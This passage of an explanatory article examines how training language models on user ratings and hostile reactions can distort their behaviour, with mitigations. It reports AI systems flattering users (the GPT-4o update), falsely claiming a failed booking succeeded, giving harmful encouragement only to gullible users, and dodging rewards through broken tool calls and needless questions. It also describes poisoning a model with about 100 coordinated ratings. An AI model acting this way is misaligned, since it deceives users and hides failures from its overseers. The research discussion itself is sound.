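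The heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward them. Removing such examples from its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem. Their data had no separate label for hostility, so a reply that made someone furious counted the same as one that got no reaction.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

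On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

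OpenAI presents this as an early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings or mention abusive users. The case shows that a company with several reward signals can still get the balance wrong, and that its checks can miss the resulting problem. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

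### Learning to avoid complaints

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from other language models that played users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the assistant badly if it told them. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

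Those users did not have to be abusive for this to happen. Hostility would have the same effect if a developer counted it as a bad rating and users became angrier at an admitted failure than at a hidden one. Zeng and colleagues found that hostile turns are more common just after an apology, so a model trained to avoid hostility could also learn to stop apologising. Hostile reactions can therefore lead to appeasement or concealment, depending on which replies users punish.

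Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only some users reward bad behaviour. In simulated therapy conversations, 2% of users were easily led and gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show this change. The researchers designed the 2% to reward harmful replies, so the experiment doesn't show how often real ratings would have this effect.

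A product in everyday use has shown milder signs of avoidance. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes how the company retrains its coding agent on users' reactions. In Cursor's test of one version, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code. But according to a summary by the news aggregator daily.dev, the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Complaints can therefore fall because the agent does better work or because it attempts less.

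### How far a few users can move a model

Most training data comes from people who aren't abusive, which should dilute the effect of those who are. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the related assumption that one user's ratings have little effect when combined with everyone else's. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the replies, and who used the ratings to promote a false claim or a bad coding habit.

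In multiple-choice tests, about 100 such ratings measurably affected a model with 7 billion weights, even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of these ratings mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings with a common aim all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other things and don't counteract this. The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. It mostly returned to its original answers about the false claims, although the coding habit carried over.

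The simulated user was deliberate and consistent, unlike most angry people. The experiment also trained the model directly on the ratings, whereas a developer can limit how many ratings it accepts from one person, discard those that accompany abuse, or train a reward model first. A reward model learns from many people, so a single outburst should barely change its scores. Judgments by trained annotators can outweigh users' reactions. If annotators prefer a calm, useful answer to a grovelling one, the reward based on their judgments can give the calm answer a positive advantage even when the user responds with an insult. Cursor's experience suggests that scattered reactions have little effect, because its training signal was so noisy that the company needed large batches to see any progress.

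These safeguards have limits. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data in some experiments and used a language model to filter out problematic conversations in others. Both measures helped in some settings, but some models learned subtler forms of manipulation instead. A reward model can also preserve a bias that many users share, as Meta's did with refusals.

Dilution therefore works better against random abuse than against abuse that regularly follows the same kind of reply. Random insults affect all kinds of replies about equally, so their effects largely cancel. But users who become abusive whenever an assistant refuses a request or admits a failure all push it in the same direction, even without coordinating. A developer could look for this pattern by comparing how often each kind of reply draws hostility. They could then exclude hostile reactions from the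 reward for refusals and admissions of failure, and have annotators judge those replies instead.
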